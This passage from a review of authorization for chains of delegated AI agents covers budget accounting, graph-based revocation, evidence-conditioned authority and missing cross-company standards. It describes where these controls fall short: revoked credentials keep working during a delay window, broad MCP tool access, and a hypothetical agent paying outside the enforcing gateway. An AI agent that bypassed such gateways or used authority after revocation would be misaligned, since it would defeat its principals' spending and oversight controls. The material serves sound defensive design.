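$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{committed} + \text{forfeited} = \text{issued}$$

Quarantined money is set aside for payments whose outcome is unknown, and committed money has been spent. If the equipment sub-agent has spent 1,900 dollars and the outcome of the 2,000-dollar travel payment is unknown, the accounts show 1,900 committed, 2,000 quarantined and 1,100 available. The software can release the 2,000 only with proof that the payment didn't happen and can't happen later. If no proof comes, it writes the money off. This may leave part of a budget unused, but it prevents the software from making the money available again just because a long time has passed without confirmation.

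The accounts also have to avoid counting the same money twice when authority to spend it is passed along two routes. If the travel and equipment sub-agents each give a final reviewer authority to spend the same 1,000 dollars, the reviewer can spend 1,000 dollars in total, not 2,000.

Zhu and Wang proved that their method keeps spending within a budget if every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the limit and if the records survive crashes. They also checked a limited model of the method by computer and tested the method with deliberate crashes in two communicating programs. In these tests, spending stayed within the budget despite retries, duplicate messages and late payments. They did not test the method in production, where an agent might find a way to pay without going through the gateway.

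### What revoking one branch should do

Suppose the manager now cancels travel for the conference. The travel sub-agent has passed some of its work to a hotel agent at another company, and it shares a payments agent with the equipment sub-agent. Cancelling travel should remove the authority of the travel sub-agent and the hotel agent, but the payments agent must still be able to pay for equipment.

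Two common ways of revoking authority fail here. If the company revokes all authority below the travel sub-agent, it also disables the payments agent. If it revokes authority only for agents in its own registry, the outside hotel agent keeps its authority.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right result by treating delegations as arrows in a graph $G$. Let $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ be all the agents that can trace a path of valid delegations back to a trusted starting point, such as the manager. If someone revokes the delegation $e$, the agents that should lose authority are

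$$T(e, G) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

An agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the revoked delegation. The payments agent still has a path through the equipment sub-agent, so it stays active. The company has to check this separately for each permission, because the payments agent should no longer pay for travel. The company also has to return unspent travel money to the shared budget, except money set aside for payments whose outcome is still unknown.

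Software that revokes several delegations at once needs to calculate their combined effect. If the manager revokes both of the payments agent's delegations, the agent has no path left and should lose its authority. But removing either delegation alone leaves the other, so software that calculates the two effects separately and then combines them will leave the agent active. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on random graphs and found that it missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases.

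They also recorded 500 runs of 25 small workflows in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 revocations. Revoking everything below the chosen delegation gave the right result in 35.7 percent of the revocations, and revoking only within one organization did so in 49.0 percent. Their own method was right every time by definition, because they scored the alternatives against it. The simpler methods' failure rates are more useful, although the workflows were controlled examples and may not resemble those in real companies. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signed evidence took nearly half a second. A service would do this when it learns of a revocation, not on every request.

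Under the rule, any one valid path is enough to give an agent authority. If a company requires two managers to approve an agent, losing either approval should end its authority, but under the rule the agent would keep it.

VERA also doesn't deliver the news of a revocation. Until it arrives, a service may keep accepting the revoked authority. If an agent makes $v$ requests a second, a service keeps a decision for a time $L$ before checking again, and the news takes a further time $d$ to arrive, the agent can make up to

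$$v(L + d)$$

requests after the revocation. At two requests a second, with decisions kept for a minute and a five-second delay, that is 130 requests. Otsuka and colleagues describe an OpenID Foundation protocol that reduces the wait by notifying services as soon as someone withdraws a credential.

Revocation can't undo everything that happened before it. Zhou and Zhang note that revocation can block future access to a file but can't recall a copy already received by an outsider. If the travel sub-agent has already sent a payment, revoking its credential won't cancel the payment, so the company must ask the payment service to cancel it.

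### Authority that shrinks when the evidence weakens

An agent's authority may also need to be reduced even if nobody has revoked it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to evidence that the agent can be trusted with it, such as test results and security checks. The evidence must be valid and apply to current conditions. For example, a company may have tested a trading agent in calm markets. If prices start to swing violently, the test results are still valid, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. The system could then lower the agent's trading limit, require a person's approval or restrict the agent to making recommendations. When conditions return to normal, the agent can regain its authority, up to a maximum set by the person or organization it works for.

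Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's limit, and the version becomes 42. The gateway rejects the order, which then needs a new decision.

Checking an agent's current version could be particularly useful when it has delegated authority to sub-agents. If a procurement agent's limit falls from 5,000 dollars to 1,000, its sub-agents' tokens may still show the old amounts. A service that reads only those tokens can't detect the change, but one that also checks the procurement agent's current version can refuse them.

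Shajari tested the system on trading scenarios with a simulated broker, and the local gateway rejected out-of-date orders before they reached the broker. The tests show that the software can enforce its rules in one domain, but not that the rules detect weak evidence in time or prevent losses. Shajari doesn't claim to prove that the method works across several companies' systems. A company would also have to decide how much evidence justifies how much authority. If the thresholds are too strict, agents will keep stopping for harmless changes, and if they're too loose, the limits will rarely change when they should.

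### The missing standard for long chains

These proposals mostly assume that the participants use compatible software and already trust certain keys or servers. Ibrahim and Li's system, for example, relies on a central service that all the agents can consult. But when agents work across companies, a hotel's server may receive a request from an agent it has never dealt with. That agent may be acting for a second agent, which is acting for a manager at a third company.

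Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found no production-ready standard that would let every service in such a chain verify it back to the person. OAuth handles a single delegation well. For longer chains, however, no widely used token format holds a complete, verifiable record of the chain, and services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. One company may call a permission "book travel" and another "create expenses", and software can't enforce the subset rule if it can't determine which is narrower.

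Some parts of the problem, such as identifying which program is calling, have better solutions. The SPIFFE standard gives each running program a short-lived credential after checking properties such as where it is running. Block, a payments company, uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production. Identifying the program doesn't establish whether a person authorized the particular action.

The protocols that connect agents leave much of authorization to other systems. Agent2Agent (A2A), introduced by Google, lets agents from different suppliers find and message one another. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do. Its operator may sign the description, but nobody else has to confirm that it is true. With MCP, an agent that logs in to a server may gain access to all of that server's tools unless the operator adds further checks.

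Later papers, mostly drafts, describe work on several of these gaps. Many of the drafts were submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the main technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so submission doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it.

| Body or protocol | April 2026 review | Work described later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | A draft framework for agent identity, with its security section unfinished | Zhu and Wang describe an individual draft for tokens that carry the user and the acting agent through a chain, without tracking a shared budget. Shajari cites another for deciding on single actions, including budgets and approvals |
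| OpenID Foundation | Tokens that name both user and agent; approval requests sent to a person's device, which the reviewers doubt can keep up with agents | Shajari describes a standard for asking a separate service whether to allow an action, with additions for agent approvals in development |
| NIST | A concept paper without instructions for implementing it | Shajari cites the same paper as evidence that the standards problem is still emerging |
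| MCP and A2A | Partial solutions that leave important identity or authorization decisions to other systems | Zhou and Zhang find that both standardize how to authenticate the parties and set broad permissions, while finer limits depend on other mechanisms |

The IETF draft for tokens that pass through a chain comes closest to filling the gap, but services would still need a shared way to compare permissions, as well as compatible records. If each company logs only its own part of a transaction, an investigator may not be able to trace a payment to the person who started the task. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4 percent of organizations said they could fully see how their agents communicated with one another.

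A company can avoid some of the risk by not passing privileged authority to outside agents. The hotel agent in the example could find a room and return an offer, and the company's own payments agent could check the offer against the shared budget and pay for the room. The hotel agent would not need permission to spend the company's money, so the company would have no permission to revoke if the manager cancelled the trip.
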